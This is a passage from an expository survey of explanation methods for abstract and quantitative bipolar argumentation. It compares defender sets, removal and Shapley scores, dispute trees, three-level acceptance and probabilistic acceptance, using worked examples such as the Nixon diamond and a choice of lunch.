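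Potyka (2018) proves in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* that DF-QuAD converges if every argument has at most one attacker or supporter in total and every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1. The Nixon arguments meet the first condition, but base scores of 1 violate the second, so the result covers only one of the two cases.

Potyka's remedy is to move each strength only part of the way towards its newly computed value. With half steps, both Nixon arguments go from 1 to 0.5 and stay there. In the limit of ever smaller steps, the strengths follow a differential equation:

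change in strength per unit of time = newly computed strength − current strength

In one of Potyka's examples, two arguments with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1 attack themselves and support each other. The computation still oscillated with steps of 0.8 but converged with steps of 0.5. There is no general proof that small steps always work, but Yin and colleagues report that such steps have worked in every known case.

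With base scores of 1, DF-QuAD only requires the two strengths to add up to 1, so 0.5 each is not the only solution. One solution gives the pacifist argument 1 and its rival 0, and another does the reverse; these correspond to the two preferred extensions. The half-step calculation ends at 0.5 each because both arguments start at 1 and the method treats them alike.

When both arguments have base scores of 0.5, each has a removal score of −0.167 for the other. A one-way attack can produce the same figures. An argument with a base score of 0.5, attacked only by an unattacked argument of strength 1/3, also ends at 1/3, and its attacker also has a removal score of −0.167. Readers therefore can't tell from the score that accepting one argument means giving up the other. Preferred semantics shows this, but it can't use evidence that favours one side. If the pacifist argument starts at 0.6 and its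 rival at 0.4, DF-QuAD gives them final strengths of 0.474 and 0.211, while the preferred extensions stay the same.

### What each answer depends on

The quantitative answers depend heavily on the base scores. If all arguments share one base score, E's removal score changes like this:

| Base score of every argument | A's final strength | Removal score of E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
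| 0.8 | 0.750 | 0.185 |
| 0.9 | 0.884 | 0.139 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Raising confidence in everything first makes E look more important and then irrelevant. It can also change the ranking, since B and C have the largest Shapley scores when confidence is 0.5, but E has the largest when it is 1.

The scores also depend on the choice of gradual semantics. With base scores of 1, the quadratic energy semantics gives A a strength of 0.862. Removing E lowers this by 0.362, and removing D or F lowers it by 0.191. None of the defenders scores 0 because two attackers of strength 1 weaken B more than one does under this semantics, whereas under DF-QuAD one alone reduces B to 0. However, A no longer reaches 1, so its strength no longer matches the grounded extension.

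Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, treat such disagreements as a reason to design new semantics. In their example, a claim about AI and jobs has a base score of 0.5, an attacker of 0.9 and supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. They report final strengths of 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy, 0.41 under a semantics based on Euler's number and 0.62 under one modelled on neural networks. The last figure would mean that the claim had gained strength overall despite the attack, but it appears to be a mistake, since the printed formula gives 0.35. With that correction, the strengths still range from 0.19 to 0.41, which is a large spread for a graph of four arguments.

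They also object that, under DF-QuAD, an attacker of strength 1 reduces its target's strength to 0 whatever the target's base score. In their own semantics, a target with a base score of 1 would keep a strength of 0.5. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. The reduction to 0 makes DF-QuAD agree with Dung's semantics when all base scores are 1, so anyone who wants the two kinds of explanation to be consistent has a reason to keep it.

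Qualitative answers can depend on the semantics instead. All the usual ones agree about the residence, but not about the earlier variant in which the John Howard is noisy and has either closed or filled up with a wedding party. Listing the defenders in the style of Borg and Bex gives:

- under grounded semantics, only the noise
- under preferred semantics, for a credulous reasoner, the noise with either the closure or the wedding
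- under preferred semantics, for a sceptical reasoner, all three

The third list contains conflicting arguments because the 2020 definition merges the defenders from every extension. However, Borg and Bex prove that the grounded list, which comes from a cautious semantics, is never larger than the others.

The choice between credulous and sceptical acceptance can matter even more. In a web shop example from *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021), a credulous reasoner can conclude that the shop is acting in bad faith, partly because the customer can't retract the complaint. The same reasoner can also reject one of the rules in the case because the customer has retracted the complaint. Both explanations are valid under preferred semantics, but they come from different extensions.

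Necessary and sufficient arguments avoid part of this problem because, once an argument counts as accepted, they are the same under all the common semantics.

### Dispute trees with scores

*Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation* (Čyras, Kampik and Weng, 2022) combines the two kinds of explanation by using contribution scores to assign arguments to the sides of a debate. The dispute tree starts from the topic argument and follows attacks and supports backwards. An argument belongs to the proponent if its contribution score for the topic argument is zero or positive, and to the opponent if it is negative.

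A tree is sufficient if it determines whether the topic's strength falls below its base score. If the strength ends at or above the base score in the full graph, it must also do so in the tree and in every larger tree that contains it. The same applies if the strength ends below the base score. In the paper's example, the topic's strength rises from 0.5 to 0.519 with five other arguments in the graph. A supporter, an attacker and an argument that weakens the attacker are enough to establish the rise. With these three, the strength reaches 0.524, and adding the strongest remaining opponent lowers it to 0.5003, just above the base score.

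In the residence example with base scores of 0.5, A's strength falls, so a sufficient tree has to guarantee a fall. The tree with only A and B does this, because D and E can weaken B but never reduce it to 0. The tree with only A and C also works. The shortest explanation of A's strength is therefore one objection, whereas the shortest explanation of A's acceptance is one defender, E.

With base scores of 1, the two methods agree. A's final strength equals its base score, so a tree has to guarantee that A's strength doesn't fall. A tree that answers both B and C with E guarantees this, as does one that answers B with D and C with F. Both are among Fan and Toni's dispute trees, and Shapley scores label the two sides correctly.

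Every removal score is 0, which puts every argument on the proponent's side, so B and C would wrongly appear as allies of the residence they attack. Gradients produce the same mistake. Čyras and colleagues anticipated that odd scores could put an attacker on the wrong side. They call their work a very preliminary step and leave the choice of score and tests with users for later.

### Accepted, contested or rejected

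Kampik and colleagues extended their work on changes in strength from quantitative frameworks to Dung's frameworks. They replace numerical strengths with three levels, the highest for sceptically accepted arguments, the middle for those only credulously accepted, and the lowest for the rest. Their definitions of sufficient, counterfactual and necessary changes then apply as before.

For the residence, A has the highest level and B the lowest. Suppose the John Howard installs better windows and cuts its prices, so someone deletes D and E. B then has the highest level and A the lowest. Deleting only D or only E would have changed nothing, so {D, E} is the only sufficient explanation. Single-removal scores did not identify this pair when the base scores were 1.

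With so few levels, ties are common. In an example from the paper, one argument starts at the highest level and another at the lowest. Adding two new arguments reverses their positions, but adding either one alone only produces a tie. Each new argument alone still counts as a sufficient explanation, as in the commodity example. Kampik and colleagues admit that this may not convince anyone and suggest counting only full reversals.

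The three levels also don't show which arguments appear together in an extension. Both Nixon arguments, which conflict, have the middle level, but so would two arguments that belong together in one of several extensions. A reader can see that an argument is contested, but not which other arguments they must reject to accept it.

### The probability that an argument is accepted

Another way to quantify acceptance is to treat the graph as uncertain instead of grading the arguments. Each argument or attack has a probability of existing. Every combination of present and absent elements is a possible world with its own extensions, and the world's probability is the product of the probabilities of its elements being present or absent.

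Alfano, Calautti and colleagues, in *On Explainable Acceptance in Probabilistic and Incomplete Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, use the example of choosing lunch to explain the idea. The diner has fish or meat, and white or red wine, but no white wine with meat. Fish is available with probability 0.6 and white wine with probability 0.8, while meat and red wine are certain to be available.

Meat belongs to at least one preferred extension in every world, so its probability of credulous acceptance is 1. It belongs to every preferred extension only in worlds without fish, so its probability of sceptical acceptance is 0.4. Neither probability is a sensible estimate of how likely the diner is to eat meat.

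To get a better one, Alfano and colleagues also assign probabilities to the extensions within a world. They treat an explanation of an extension as a sequence of choices that produces it. If everything is available, the diner first chooses between fish and meat, with probability 1/2 each. Choosing meat settles the wine, but choosing fish leaves a second choice between white and red. The three possible meals therefore have these probabilities:

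| Meal | Choices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and white wine | fish, then white | 1/4 |
| Fish and red wine | fish, then red | 1/4 |
| Meat and red wine | meat | 1/2 |

Giving each meal a probability of 1/3 would have made fish more likely only because it goes with two wines. Across all four worlds, the probability of meat is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 and that of fish is 0.30.

The method can be applied to the residence by treating every base score of 0.5 as the probability that the argument exists. A is then present and accepted with probability 0.391, close to its DF-QuAD strength of 0.383. The values are close because DF-QuAD's formula gives exactly the probability that the topic is present and belongs to the grounded extension when the graph has only attacks, each argument has a single path to the topic, and the arguments exist independently. The residence breaks only the single-path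 condition, since E attacks both B and C. If E is missing, both objections are more likely to succeed at once, and DF-QuAD does not account for this connection.

The agreement is weaker for the Nixon arguments. If each exists with probability 0.5, each is accepted with probability 0.375, compared with a DF-QuAD strength of 0.333. If both certainly exist, each is accepted with probability 0.5, the same value at which Potyka's half steps end.

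Probabilities have a clearer meaning than strengths, but they can take far more computation. DF-QuAD needs one pass through the seven arguments about accommodation, while the probabilistic method in principle has to consider 2⁷ = 128 worlds. Unlike Fan and Toni's explanations, these are meant to record the choices behind an extension, but no world of the accommodation framework leaves any choice open. A student would learn that A is accepted with probability 0.391, but not that D, E and F are the reasons.

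### What each method needs, answers and leaves out

| Method | Input | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of defenders | arguments, attacks and a rule for acceptance | Which arguments are enough to defend the conclusion? | how convincing each argument is, and usually the objections |
| Necessary arguments | the same | Which arguments can the conclusion not do without? | defenders that can replace each other |
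| Removal scores | a graph with base scores and a gradual semantics | How much would the strength change without this argument? | defenders that can replace each other, unless someone scores them as a set |
| Gradient scores | the same | How much would a slightly higher base score matter? | the effect of large changes |
| Shapley scores | the same, and strengths for every smaller version of the graph | How can the total change be divided among the arguments? | which arguments are enough together |
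| Dispute trees with scores | a graph without loops, base scores, a gradual semantics and a type of score | Which part of the debate settles whether the strength rises or falls? | the size of the change |
| Three levels of acceptance | two versions of a graph and a rule for acceptance | Which changes altered the order of two arguments? | which arguments exclude each other |
| Probability of acceptance | probabilities for arguments and attacks, and a rule for acceptance | How likely is the conclusion to be accepted? | which arguments defend it |
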